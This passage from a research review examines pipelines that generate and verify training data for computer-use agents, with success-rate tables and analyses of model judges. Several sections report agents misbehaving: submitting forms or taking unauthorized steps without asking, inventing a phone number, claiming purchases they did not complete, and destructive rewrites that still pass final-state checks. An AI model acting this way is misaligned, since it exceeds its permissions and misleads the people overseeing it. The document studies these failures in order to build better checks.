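P(i) = R_i / Σ R_k

where *R_i* is its score and the sum covers the whole dataset. A complete failure scores 1, so training still uses it a fifth as often as a perfect run. A score of 3 can describe a run that ends in a loop or an error, and training uses it three-fifths as often. If half of a dataset scored 5 and the other half scored 2, the weaker half would supply 29% of the training examples.

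Sun and colleagues defend this by arguing that incomplete attempts make up a large part of the data and often contain useful exploration. The argument is partly convincing because the agent learns one step at a time, and the first few clicks of a failed attempt may be correct. But the score applies to the whole trajectory, so the wrong clicks get the same weight as the right ones.

The team compared graded sampling with using all trajectories equally and with keeping only the complete ones. Graded sampling did best on AndroidWorld and on the harder version of AndroidControl, a benchmark of recorded phone tasks. In the harder version, the agent sees only the overall goal. Keeping only complete trajectories helped slightly with overall goals but made the agent worse at following instructions for individual steps. The complete-only dataset was presumably smaller, which may explain part of the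 difference.

The scores rank attempts in much the same order as human scores do. On a sample of 100 trajectories that people also scored, the rank correlation was about 0.8 for both phones and websites. This correlation doesn't show that an attempt with a score of 4 finished the task.

**Results.** The table gives success rates for two of the three base models that the team trained.

| Training data | AndroidWorld, Qwen2-VL-7B | AndroidWorld, InternVL2-8B | WebArena, Qwen2-VL-7B | WebArena, InternVL2-8B |
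|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89% | 2.23% | 7.47% | 0.00% |
| 1,000 task-first trajectories | 6.25% | 4.46% | 7.05% | 4.56% |
| 1,500 task-first trajectories, some from Self-Instruct | 9.82% | 5.36% | 5.39% | 7.05% |
| 1,000 OS-Genesis trajectories | 17.41% | 16.96% | 10.79% | 9.96% |

OS-Genesis's main claim is that its method nearly doubled performance on AndroidWorld, from 9.82% to 17.41%. The lower score comes from a model trained on a larger set of task-first data, not from the untrained model, so the comparison is demanding. But the test used only 112 tasks, so the difference is eight or nine tasks. All three base models improved in the same way, which makes the result more convincing. GPT-4o, which produced the data, scored 23.70%.

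The WebArena gains are smaller and less even. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the success rate on the code-hosting site rose from 6.35% to 15.87%, but on the shopping site it fell from 12.50% to 7.14%. The untrained InternVL2 models could hardly produce an answer in the right format, so part of their improvement comes from learning it. More task-first data did not reliably help. Qwen2-VL-7B did worse after training on 1,500 such trajectories than without that training.

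Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4o attempt 500 tasks that people had written for AndroidControl. Agents trained on these attempts did worse than agents trained on the same number of OS-Genesis trajectories. This doesn't show that people write worse tasks, because they wrote these for other phones with other content, and Sun and colleagues suggest that some didn't fit the apps as GPT-4o found them. A fairer test would have people write tasks while looking at the same screens that OS-Genesis used.

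When people also carried out the tasks, their recordings were better training data than OS-Genesis's. Agents trained on OS-Genesis data achieved a little over 80% of the success rate of agents trained on the human recordings. But both success rates include what the model could already do before training, so OS-Genesis data produced less than 80% of the improvement that the human recordings did.

Performance generally rose with the number of trajectories and then leveled off. The team suggests that the base models may be too small to learn more, or that the exploration and GPT-4o's skill may limit what new trajectories can add. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A larger student model would help if the base models are too small, while new applications or a better teacher model would help if the trajectories are the limit.

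### Replaying tutorials

AgentTrek and TongUI are closer to Microsoft's approach. According to Wei and colleagues, both pipelines collect tutorials from the web, turn them into tasks with step-by-step instructions, and have an agent replay the steps in working software. A tutorial on LibreOffice's recovery settings would lead the agent to the right panel, and its existence suggests that people want to know how to use those settings.

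Wei and colleagues object that such a pipeline can't go beyond the tutorials people have written. A tutorial may also describe an older version of the program, so an agent that follows it may look for a menu that has moved. Even if the agent finds another way, its recorded actions won't match the written plan.

Generating trajectories from tutorials is cheap, at about $0.55 each for AgentTrek, according to Xie and colleagues. In a comparison by Murty and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on AgentTrek data scored 16.3% on WebArena, the same as the much smaller NNetNav model. But the comparison favors exploration, because NNetNav's training data came from exploring WebArena's own sites, while web tutorials presumably describe other sites.

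### Joining easy tasks into a hard one

Both task-first and exploration-first methods tend to produce short tasks. Xie and colleagues' AgentSynth pipeline makes longer ones by adding one small task at a time. For example, a LibreOffice task might start with typing a shopping list, continue with saving the file, and end with setting the program to save every three minutes.

A model first takes on a persona, looks at the desktop, and proposes a task that should take only a few actions. An agent gets at most ten steps to complete it, and a model judge checks the result. If the agent completed only part of the task, a model rewrites the task to match what the agent did. A model then proposes a follow-up task that builds on the current screen. Finally, a summarizer turns the sequence of tasks into one instruction. The first task alone counts as level 1, and a summary of all six tasks counts as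 level 6.

An agent that receives the finished instruction has to plan the whole sequence, but the agent that generates the data only has to solve the next small task, so generation stays reliable as the tasks get longer. The pipeline obtained a complete trajectory for 65% of level 1 tasks and 52% of level 6 tasks, compared with only 11% when a model wrote a long task all at once. From level 1 to level 6, the average length grew from 5 steps to 45, and the average number of applications from 1.2 to 3.3.

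The team produced more than 6,000 tasks this way. OpenAI's o4-mini, without planning software, succeeded on 18% of the level 1 tasks and 4% of the level 6 tasks. GPT-5.1, with planning software, succeeded on 62% of level 1 tasks and 14% of level 6 tasks. People completed 70% of a sample of 20 level 6 tasks, so the models' low scores at that level are not simply due to broken tasks.

But nobody decides in advance how a chain will end, and some of the results are odd. One chain begins with a student looking up a college's graduation date. At level 4, the task is to find the date and then scroll the calendar back from March 2025 to June 2024 to prepare for adding the event. At level 6, the task is a sensible request to create the event with a note and a reminder, but the recording still contains the month-by-month scrolling.

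In another chain, a teenager is preparing to talk to a parent about investments in fossil fuels. Part of the task is to enter two numbers in a LibreOffice spreadsheet and select them "to initiate the creation of a pivot table". A pivot table of two numbers would be useless, and the task ends before the table is created. The wording suggests that the agent got stuck and that the rewriting prompt produced a description of the steps completed so far, though Xie and colleagues don't comment on this example.

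Human reviewers found 91 of 100 sampled tasks feasible and realistic, and agreed with the judge's verdict in 88% of cases. When the team altered successful runs so that they narrowly missed the goal, for instance by saving a file in the wrong folder, the judge still accepted 12% of them. Such errors accumulate when subtasks are chained. If each accepted subtask independently had a 95% chance of being complete, only 74% of six-part chains would be fully complete.

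Xie and colleagues use the tasks as a benchmark and do not report training an agent on the trajectories. The steep fall in success rates shows that the tasks are hard to carry out, but it does not measure how much an agent would learn from them.

### Branching from a successful recording

ANCHOR avoids much of the aimlessness by starting from tasks that an agent has already completed well. It uses 117 task setups from OSWorld and 51 from WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows. For each setup, strong agents produced successful runs, and people checked that the chosen run met the request, took no detours and caused no side effects.

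GPT-5.1 then picks three to five branch points in each run, usually where a new window has opened or more content has come into view, and proposes new tasks that continue from there. The program replays the run up to the branch point, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries out the new task. In LibreOffice, the Options window is a good branch point because it lists dozens of settings. A single run that reaches it can lead to separate tasks about automatic saving, fonts or user details, and GPT-5.1 can see most of the categories before it writes the tasks.

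If Claude departs from the task, a model can change the task to match what Claude did. In one example, the agent clicks font size 19 instead of 20, and the task becomes a request for size 19. This turns a mistake into a correct example, but it shifts the tasks toward whatever the agent happened to do, and people don't often ask for size 19. Claude's reasoning may also still mention size 20. The team checks each step against the final task and drops the steps that don't fit, which would catch some of these cases.

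The pipeline produced 1,777 trajectories, which averaged 17 steps and cost $0.47 each. Human reviewers agreed with its final judge on 87 of 100 accepted trajectories. Wei and colleagues then trained three models on equal numbers of trajectories from different sources and tested them on OSWorld tasks that had not served as seeds. The human recordings came from the dataset that Wang and colleagues collected for *OpenCUA*.

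| Base model | No training | Task first | Human recordings | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 0.47% | 5.14% | 5.14% | 7.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.93% | 5.61% | 4.67% | 7.94% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.82% | 17.75% | 16.35% | 20.56% |

ANCHOR did best with every model, but its lead over task-first data was only four to six tasks out of 214, a total inferred from the percentages. Its training data also came from the benchmark's own virtual machines, with the same kinds of files and settings as the test. The human recordings covered the same applications but came from people's work elsewhere. Some of ANCHOR's advantage over human data may therefore come from familiarity with the test environment.

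On the LibreOffice task, the model trained on task-first data interpreted the request correctly but opened an unrelated settings panel and never recovered. The model trained on human recordings kept switching between tabs in the wrong window. The ANCHOR model found the right panel and changed the interval to three minutes. Wei and colleagues attribute its success to the many trajectories that branch from the Options window, which is plausible, but one example can't establish it.

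More varied data may also delay saturation like that seen with OS-Genesis. Adding 600 Windows trajectories to 1,000 Ubuntu ones raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's OSWorld score from 7.94% to 9.95%, even though OSWorld runs on Ubuntu.

### Planning routes on a map of the app

*SEE* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), a study of phone apps, also aims for long tasks but separates exploration from task writing completely. An agent first explores an app and builds a map of its screens and the actions that lead from one to another. A language model then takes a sample of screens, arranges them as a list of subgoals and writes a task to cover them. A search algorithm finds a route through the map. The routes average 14.8 steps, and each new one takes little computation because no agent has to work it out.

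While exploring the workplace app DingTalk, the agent reached 80% of the functions listed in the manual in about 400 actions. Neither random clicking nor a language model alone reached that level reliably. The agent also records interruptions such as phone calls and permission requests, which other pipelines often throw away.

The main weakness is the map's accuracy. A separate model judged 27% to 30% of the links in the raw map wrong, and 9% to 11% wrong after a check that compared the screens before and after each action. If one link in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, about a fifth of average-length routes contain no wrong link (0.9 to the power of 14.8). The true share could be quite different because some links appear in many routes, and Fan and colleagues don't describe testing the finished routes in the app.

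The map also treats a shopping cart as the same screen before and after the user adds something to it. This keeps the map manageable, but if the dataset reuses screenshots from the exploration, a route could include a step that adds an item, followed by a screenshot of the cart without it.

The tasks often read like tours of the app. One starts "Plan a hotel booking journey starting from an international search screen" and then lists the screens in order. Another goes from a live-streaming page through trending videos and a search page to the upload of an identity document, a sequence few people would follow.

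Training on these routes still raised Qwen3-VL-4B's success rate on AndroidControl from 60.1% to 67.8% when the model was given only the overall goal. The success rate is measured on individual steps, so we can't tell from it how many more tasks the agent would finish.

### Adding alternatives to human recordings

*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) uses a model to expand a set of human recordings. Two people recorded 312 Windows tasks in one day, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning that the recordings lacked. The team then showed Claude each recorded screen, with the task and the person's earlier steps, and collected nine other suggestions for what to do next. Where a person opened LibreOffice's Tools menu and clicked Options, for example, Claude might suggest the keyboard shortcut. This produced about 27,000 training samples for a model called PC Agent-E.

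The team tested it on WindowsAgentArena-V2, their corrected selection of 141 Windows tasks. The base model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 14.9%. Training on the human recordings alone raised the score only to 17.2%, while adding Claude's alternatives raised it to 36.0%. For comparison, the team had Claude attempt each of the 312 tasks ten times from start to finish. Training on those 3,120 trajectories gave 26.2%.

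He et al. attribute the difference to errors that accumulate when Claude works alone. When Claude only suggests alternatives, each sample starts from a screen that a person reached. Suggesting alternatives also takes about 3 hours instead of 900, because Claude doesn't have to wait for real software to respond.

However, the comparison may exaggerate the benefit. The team doesn't mention removing Claude's failed attempts from the 3,120 trajectories, and Claude fails about two-thirds of the tasks in the benchmark. A filtered set might have done considerably better.

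The speed also has a drawback, because nobody ran the alternative actions Claude suggested. The human recording shows that the task could be completed from each screen, but not that Claude's suggestion would have worked there. A suggested click could miss its button or open the wrong menu, and nothing in the sample would show it. About nine in ten of the 27,000 samples are untested suggestions, and He and colleagues don't report how many would have worked.

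## What does running the generated actions catch?

Most developers run the generated actions in software and use the result as a test, though PC Agent-E does not. How much this catches depends on what they check. In the weakest tests, they check only whether the actions ran. Some also check beforehand that the task is possible, and the strictest compare the final state of the files or database with what the user wanted.

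The table shows the difference for an invented task, in which a user asks an agent to move this Thursday's budget review from 2 pm to 3 pm.

| Test | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The actions run without an error | The agent tries to press a button that doesn't exist | The agent moves a different meeting |
| The task is possible at the start | The calendar has no budget review on Thursday | The agent moves every future budget review as well |
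| The final state is right | The agent moves every future budget review as well | The agent moves a client meeting by mistake, then moves it back |

### Actions that run without an error

In Microsoft's Word pipeline, running the generated actions caught invented buttons but couldn't catch a run that highlighted the wrong words. It caught the invented buttons only because the actions refer to buttons by name. An agent that works from screenshots gives a screen position instead, and a click at any position will run. If the click lands on an empty part of the page, nothing happens and no error appears.

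Results from the Fara1.5 project suggest that running the generated actions would catch few mistakes today. Awadallah and colleagues had a model judge label the mistakes in GPT-5.4's flawed attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks. In 80% of these attempts, GPT-5.4 left part of the task undone. In 31%, at least one click missed its target, and in 17%, GPT-5.4 used a wrong value or broke one of the user's conditions. All of these mistakes can happen without an error message. Only about 4% of the attempts ran into a page failure, a CAPTCHA or a login wall, and none contained a malformed command.

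In a typical example, one of the smaller Fara1.5 models was asked to find five early-application listings for chemistry research jobs in Madison, Wisconsin. It opened LinkedIn, closed a pop-up, scrolled through the results and returned five listings. Every action worked, but one of the jobs was in Verona, a different town.

### Tasks that are possible from the start

A model that writes desktop tasks may write one involving a report that doesn't exist. In *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA and the University of Washington point out that such tasks waste attempts and can teach the student model to invent files. They therefore had the task-writing model list five yes-or-no conditions with each task.

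In their example, the task is to open a quarterly report and add a chart of the revenue column. The conditions might include that the file Q3.xlsx is on the desktop, that LibreOffice's spreadsheet program is there, and that nobody has locked the screen. A judge then answers each question using a screenshot and the setup file, which lists the documents, programs and browser tabs that the desktop started with. If *v* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the task goes ahead only when

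v₁ · v₂ · v₃ · v₄ · v₅ = 1

so a single "no" is enough to reject it. The task writer then receives the answers and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The setup file allows more varied tasks than the screenshot alone, because a task can involve a file that isn't open yet. The tasks also use realistic material, including 912 spreadsheets from Excel forums and presentations from a collection of about 10,000.

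Since the check runs before the first action, it can't catch a wrong click. It also covers only the conditions that the task writer thinks of. None of the conditions in the example covers whether the report has a revenue column, and the judge can't see the file's columns if the file isn't open. One model, Kimi-K2.5, writes the task, answers the questions and carries out the attempt. If it makes a wrong assumption when writing the task, it may well make the same one when judging.

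The dataset has 93,000 trajectories, but Jung and colleagues ran the check on only part of it and don't report how large that part is. For the rest, the model proposed a task once and no judge reviewed it. No independent check follows the attempt either, only Kimi-K2.5's own report of whether it succeeded. The team suggests that later users could filter the data by these reports.

Training on the ProCUA data still raised the OSWorld score of UI-TARS 7B, an open computer-use agent, from 26.3% to 45.0%, while training on the human recordings from *OpenCUA* lowered it to between 8% and 10%. The best ProCUA result came after about 4,800 training steps, and training on the human data ran for only 750, but two samples of the ProCUA data already gave scores of 27.3% and 30.9% at around 700 steps. Some of the ProCUA desktops came from OSWorld's own example setups, so part of the advantage may come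 from familiarity with the test environment. The comparison also doesn't isolate the feasibility check, so its contribution to the gain is unknown.

### Comparing the software before and after

To check whether an agent did what the user asked, a developer has to see what the agent changed. On a live shopping site, the agent may reach a page that confirms the order, but the developer can't open the shop's database to see what the order contains. The developer also can't restore the site for the next attempt, or know the right answer in advance when prices change every day. A developer who controls the software can do all of this. They can choose the starting state, save a copy, let the agent work, and compare the result with the copy.

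FaraGen1.5, the pipeline that produced the training data for Fara1.5, uses both settings. For live sites, one model explores each site and writes a summary, and a second model invents tasks from the summary. Some tasks take one to five steps, while others take more than fifty. A third model removes tasks that are unrealistic or have no clear goal, but the pipeline does not check at this stage whether the site can do what the task requires.

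The team also built six imitation websites, for email, calendars, media streaming, machine-learning experiments, marketplaces and scheduling. For each one, people first recorded themselves using that kind of site. A coding agent, GitHub Copilot, then turned the recordings into a specification and wrote the site, including its database and realistic contents. The email site, for example, holds the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm. The first versions typically had buttons that did nothing and pages that contradicted one another, so people reviewed each site and sent it back for changes, usually three to five times.

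The task writer can search the database and browse the site, so it can base tasks on messages and meetings that exist. This avoids much of the guesswork of inventing tasks from a start screen. GPT-5.4, which the team calls the solver, then attempts each task, and the program resets the database afterwards.

**A worked example.** Awadallah and colleagues don't publish a database comparison, so this one is invented. Suppose that the budget review repeats every Thursday. The agent opens this week's meeting and changes the time to 3 pm. The calendar then offers two options, to change only this meeting or the whole series, and the agent picks the series. The last screenshot shows the current week, with the review at 3 pm, and looks right. If the site stores each meeting as a separate row, the comparison contains these changes:

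| Row | Meeting | Start before | Start after | Requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | Budget review, October 8 | 14:00 | 15:00 | Yes |
| 213 | Budget review, October 15 | 14:00 | 15:00 | No |
| 214 | Budget review, October 22 | 14:00 | 15:00 | No |

The comparison tool, sqldiff, only lists the changes. A model judge fills the role of the last column by deciding whether the changes match the task and whether anything else changed. An exact comparison with an expected list would probably be too strict, because software also records harmless changes. For instance, opening an email usually marks it as read.

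The strongest test in FaraGen1.5 therefore still relies on a model judge, though a short list of changed rows is much easier to judge than a series of screenshots. The team reports that this judge makes fewer labeling errors than the Universal Verifier, the model judge it uses for live sites, but gives no error rate for either.

For tasks that only require an answer, such as finding the time of a meeting, the program compares the agent's reply with one prepared in advance. The team doesn't mention comparing the database in these cases, so an agent that found the right time but deleted an email along the way might pass.

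**The admission rule.** A trajectory enters the training data only if it passes three checks:

- Correctness. On the imitation sites, the changes or the answer must be right. On live sites, the Universal Verifier must give a score of at least 0.8 out of 1.
- Efficiency. A model judge looks for loops and unnecessary actions and must give a rating of at least 4 out of 5.
- Critical points. The agent must have stopped to ask the user wherever it lacked permission or information, for example before an unauthorized payment.

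Some checks can catch errors that others miss. If the agent moves a client meeting and then moves it back, the start times in the database will be correct, but the efficiency judge may reject the unnecessary steps. If the agent invents a phone number to complete a form, it may still finish in few steps, but the critical-point check is meant to catch the invented number.

However, most of the data never goes through a database comparison. The imitation sites supply 12.8% of Fara1.5's training samples, while web trajectories, which come mostly from live sites, make up 60%.

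### Mistakes on live websites

Deleting a bad recording doesn't undo what the agent did on a live site. Awadallah and colleagues forbid the solver to take dangerous or irreversible actions on the web, such as creating accounts or posting on forums. A second model plays the user and answers the solver's questions, so that the recordings include conversations. The researchers also had to deal with the risk that this simulated user might approve a real order if the solver asked whether to place one.

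Before the simulated user can reply, another model therefore compares the question with a list of forbidden subjects. The list includes:

- creating accounts, logging in and changing subscriptions
- paying and completing bookings
- sending messages and posting in public
- changing real data and giving out sensitive personal information

If the solver only needs to know how to sort results or which option the user prefers, the simulated user answers. Otherwise, the program stops the attempt and discards the recording. The simulated user would presumably answer a question about window or aisle seats, but a request to confirm the booking would end the attempt.

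This gate runs only when the solver asks something, which leaves an important gap. If GPT-5.4 submits a form without asking, the critical-point check can keep the recording out of the training data, but the website has already received the form. Such cases seem to be rare. In the benchmark runs, the judge found an unauthorized step of this kind in 1.4% of GPT-5.4's flawed attempts on Online-Mind2Web and 0.2% on WebVoyager. GPT-5.4 had no way to ask a user in those runs, so the rates during data generation may differ. But a pipeline making many thousands of attempts could still submit some real forms.

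Gates and bans also remove the recordings that would show a student model how to complete a purchase or send a message, which is one reason the Fara team built its own sites.

### Generating the software and the checks together

Six imitation sites are few, and people had to record and review each one. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole process and produced 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, 16 of them desktop applications and 94 imitation websites. Each task comes with a program that inspects the final state and returns a score between 0 and 1.

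Two coding agents prepare each task. The Generator sets up two virtual machines, one in the starting state and one with the task already done. The Discriminator writes the checking program. It has access to the task and both machines but not to the Generator's scripts.

The separation prevents checks that test whether somebody repeated the construction steps, which an agent doing both jobs would tend to write. If the task is to add a total below a column, for example, such an agent might build the finished version with a formula and then write a program that accepts only that formula, although another formula would give the same total.

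The two agents continue until the program can tell the machines apart. Language models then vote on whether the task is clear, consistent and hard to cheat. Finally, a strong model attempts the task to confirm that it is possible and that the score reflects success.

A checking program can pass the test of telling two machines apart fairly easily. If the task is to chart the revenue column, a program that looks for any chart gives the right result on both machines, because one has no chart and the other has the correct one. But the program would also accept a chart of the wrong column. The vote and the trial attempt may catch this, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some checks could still be too loose.

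They also acknowledge that a check of the final state can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of actions that ends in the same state, and that better programs of this kind wouldn't fix this. An agent could delete a small spreadsheet, retype it with the correction, and get full marks. A student model that learned this habit could lose data in a spreadsheet too large to retype.

The team used the checks mainly for reinforcement learning, on 10,858 of the tasks. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, improved from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified, and a much larger model in the same family improved from 62.2% to 72.6%. On WebArena, whose sites were not part of the training, the two models gained 3.7 and 2.0 points. The team did the largest training runs only once, so the smaller WebArena gain could be due to chance. The checks can also filter recordings for supervised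 fine-tuning. In one experiment, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt the tasks and kept only the attempts with a full score.

That experiment bears on how many environments a developer should build. The results in *CUA-Gym* don't show that the diversity of environments matters more than the amount of data, although Awadallah and colleagues cite the paper in support of that claim. With about 3,000 recordings in each case, using 80 environments instead of 10 gave only a modest improvement. Doubling the recordings in the 80 environments gave a substantially larger one. Wang and colleagues did not try doubling the recordings in the 10 environments, so we can't tell whether the extra data would have helped as much with fewer environments.

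### When the imitation is broken

The database comparison depends on the software working. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 unrepaired websites that language models had generated in six areas, including shopping, banking and healthcare. Each site had 15 to 30 pages. A search program tried sequences of actions up to a maximum length and found a way to complete only 48.6% of the tasks. People completed 36.9%.

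One of the sites was a shop, where the task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The pages looked plausible, but the task was impossible for four reasons:

- The site had no working route to the shopping cart.
- The mouse cost $24.99 in the product list and $34.99 on its own page.
- The "Add to cart" button changed the page but not the database.
- The completion check required the order to have the status "placed", but no button could set it.

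The third defect would make two kinds of check disagree about a correct action. A judge looking at screenshots would see the mouse in the cart and might accept the step, while a database comparison would show no change and reject it. The fourth defect would make every attempt fail, whatever the agent did.

To repair the sites, the team combined fixed rules with four GPT-4 checkers, each for a different type of defect. A program fixed the defects in order of importance and rechecked the affected pages. This took about 18 minutes per site and raised the share of feasible tasks to 94.8%. People then completed 91.4%. The fixed rules alone reached only 53.2%, because they can find a link that leads nowhere but often overlook a missing step in a longer process.

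Since the search program also guided the repairs, it might have missed the same problems before and after them. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested 720 tasks for each method with a second, separately written program, and replayed 240 of them by hand. They counted a task as falsely feasible if the first program had passed it but both other checks found it impossible. The rate was 12.4% on the original sites and 2.3% after the repairs.

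These figures don't apply directly to Fara's imitation sites, which people had reviewed several times. Awadallah and colleagues don't report a defect rate, but GPT-5.4 completed 79.4% of held-out tasks on the six sites. If the checks were accurate, at least that share of the tasks is possible. Some of the rest may be impossible, but GPT-5.4's own mistakes probably account for many of the failures.

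How much damage a broken site does depends on the kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers usually discard failed attempts, so an impossible task mostly wastes money unless a faulty check accepts it. In reinforcement learning, the agent gets a low score for actions that would have been right on a working site. Zhang and colleagues trained small agents this way and tested them on other benchmarks:

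| Training | WebArena subset | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired sites, reward only for finishing the task | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired sites, reward for progress as well | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

WebShop is a simulated online shop. Repairing the sites clearly helped on the two simpler benchmarks. On WebArena, the difference between the first two rows is within the margin of error. A clear gain came only with rewards for progress, which the program calculates from the database.

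An imitation website can also work perfectly and still differ from the real one. The websites in *CUA-Gym* have no real logins, slow connections, rate limits or rare server failures, so an agent trained there gets little practice with them.

Awadallah and colleagues built imitations of Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub to test whether skills learned on them carry over to the live sites. A model trained on recordings from the imitations completed 83.4% of the tasks on the live sites, compared with 73.4% for a model trained without those recordings. This suggests that the imitations are realistic enough to be useful. But the second model had only a small amount of data from unrelated sites, so some of the 10-point gain may come from having more training data of any kind.

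### Screens with no software behind them

Some professional programs are expensive to license or hard to set up, and they are also difficult to imitate. *AutoGUIWorld* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to draw the screens instead of running the software. The generator first draws a desktop with some open windows. Language models then create a task that fits the picture, plan a series of actions, and describe what each action should change. After each action, the image generator edits the current picture to show the result, and another model finds the click's coordinates.

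In the LibreOffice task from *ANCHOR*, for example, the plan might be to click Tools and then Options, and the generator would draw the open menu. If it drew a menu item that LibreOffice doesn't have, a click on that item would appear to work, because no real software handles the click. The tests in this section couldn't reveal the mistake, since there are no actions to run and no final state to inspect.

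The team instead used a model to check the pictures, and it flagged a mismatch with the action in 3.04% of 42,526 transitions from one desktop screen to the next. Removing steps with other faults, such as a click on something that wasn't in the picture, lowered the rate to 2.08%. In the remaining mismatches, the generator had, for example, changed a typed command, invented text in a document or failed to show the effect of an action.

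Even a low error rate adds up over a whole task. If each step had an independent 2.08% chance of an error, about 22% of trajectories with the Ubuntu average of 11.9 steps would contain at least one (1 − 0.9792^11.9). The true number of errors may be higher, because the model judges whether the picture fits the action, and a convincing picture of a menu that doesn't exist can pass that check.

Tasks in the generated data also go unusually smoothly. Nearly all the desktop trajectories end in success, and the plans include no obstacles. A student model trained only on this data would see few examples like the sold-out hotel in Fara1.5's recording.

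Training on the 79,266 samples still helped Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on real software, raising its score from 33.0% to 40.8% on OSWorld and from 14.0% to 32.2% on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific programs. Agents can evidently learn something useful from screens that no program produced, perhaps because many menus and dialogs work alike.

Part of the OSWorld gain may simply come from the model learning to work within the setup that Yang and colleagues used. The same model, before any extra training, scored 54.5% on OSWorld-Verified in tests by Wang and colleagues. The two editions of the benchmark differ, but a gap this large suggests that the model was working well below its ability in Yang and colleagues' setup.

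The Chrome results are the most worrying. Chrome supplied 44% of the training samples, more than any other environment, yet the model's score on Chrome tasks fell from 39.0% to 26.0% on OSWorld and from 11.2% to 0% on WindowsAgentArena. The team doesn't explain the drop. The drawn browser may have behaved differently from the real one, but finding out would require running the recorded actions in Chrome.

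## How far can a model be trusted to judge whether a task was done?

On a live website, a developer can't compare databases and has only the screenshots, the list of actions and the agent's own account of what it did. Most pipelines give these to a language model and ask whether the agent completed the task. GPT-4o judged the trajectories for Microsoft's Word agent this way, and it scored OS-Genesis attempts from 1 to 5.

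Model judges differ mainly in what they receive. The standard judge in *OSReward* gets all of the agent's thoughts and actions but only the last five screenshots. WebVoyager's judge gets up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not its actions. WebJudge, the judge for Online-Mind2Web, lists the key points of the task, rates each screenshot for relevance, and then decides from the most relevant screenshots and the full list of actions. It doesn't use the final answer, because the agent may have made it up.

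### What an accepted failure costs

If a judge rejects a good trajectory, the developer loses the money spent on it, about a dollar in Microsoft's web pipeline. Accepting a failed one (a false positive) is worse, because the student learns to copy the failure. Developers who select training data therefore care most about precision, the share of accepted trajectories that really succeeded.

Precision depends on the teacher as well as the judge. Let *s* be the share of the teacher's attempts that succeed, *r* the share of successes that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of failures that it accepts. Accepted successes then make up *sr* of all attempts, and accepted failures make up (1 − *s*)*f*. The share of bad trajectories among those accepted is

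b = (1 − s)f / (sr + (1 − s)f)

and precision is 1 − *b*. The figures below are illustrations, not measurements, and assume that the judge accepts 80% of successes.

| Teacher's success rate | Failures accepted | Bad trajectories in the accepted data |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 47% |
| 30% | 2% | 5.5% |
| 83% | 30% | 7% |

The 83% matches GPT-5.4's score on Online-Mind2Web. A much better teacher reduces the share of failed trajectories in the data almost as much as a much better judge does, but only on tasks that are easy for the teacher. GPT-5.1 completed 62% of AgentSynth's shortest tasks and 14% of its longest. If the judge accepted 30% of failures, failed trajectories would make up 19% of the accepted data for the shortest tasks and 70% for the longest.

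A better teacher's failures may also be harder to detect. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) found that judges wrongly accept more failures from stronger agents, presumably because these failures look more like successes. So *f* may rise as *s* rises, and the 7% in the table is probably too optimistic.

A model judge's wrong acceptances matter less when most of the trajectories it checks are successes. For Meta's phone dataset, *DigiData* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), people recorded the trajectories, and about 95% succeeded. A model judge checked them, and human reviewers rechecked only those it rejected. This recovers good recordings that the judge wrongly rejected but can't catch failures it accepted. In a separate test, the team's GPT-4o judge accepted 86% of successes and 10% of failures. At those rates, under 1% of the trajectories it accepted would be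 failures. If the trajectories came from a model that succeeds 30% of the time, the figure would be 21%.

### What the tests of judges found

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, April 2025) was the first large test of judges for web agents. Experts labeled 1,302 trajectories from five benchmarks and four agent models. Two experts both labeled some of these trajectories, all GPT-4o's attempts at WebArena tasks, and agreed on 89.3% of them.

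The most precise of the 12 model judges, GPT-4o with the accessibility tree of the final page, reached 69.8% precision, so about 30% of the trajectories it accepted were failures. A version of the judge from NNetNav, the pipeline that names tasks after exploring, reached only 52.5%. The benchmarks' own checking scripts reached 83.8% precision but accepted only 56% of the successful trajectories. One script rejected a correct answer because the agent had written a full sentence instead of only "Acadia National Park".

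Judges often accepted the agent's description of events. In one example, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another, the agent opened an item in the first row of a page but wrote in its reasoning that the item was in the second row, and the judge repeated the mistake. Judges were even worse at identifying side effects. When GPT-4o mini reported one, it was right only about 7% of the time.

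Newer models are better judges. *OSReward* tested 27 models in July 2026 on 1,019 trajectories from websites, phones and desktops, each labeled by three people. Of these trajectories, 284 are hard cases, mostly ones on which the labelers first disagreed.

| Judge | Failures accepted, all | Successes accepted, all | Failures accepted, hard cases | Successes accepted, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
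| GPT-4o | 31% | 97% | 83% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 87% | 37% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 91% | 30% | 70% |

GPT-4o accepted nearly every hard case, whether the attempt had succeeded or failed, so its verdicts on them were almost uninformative. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge on both sets. But if it filtered attempts by a teacher that succeeds 30% of the time, about 22% of the accepted trajectories would still be failures, even at its lower error rate on the full set.

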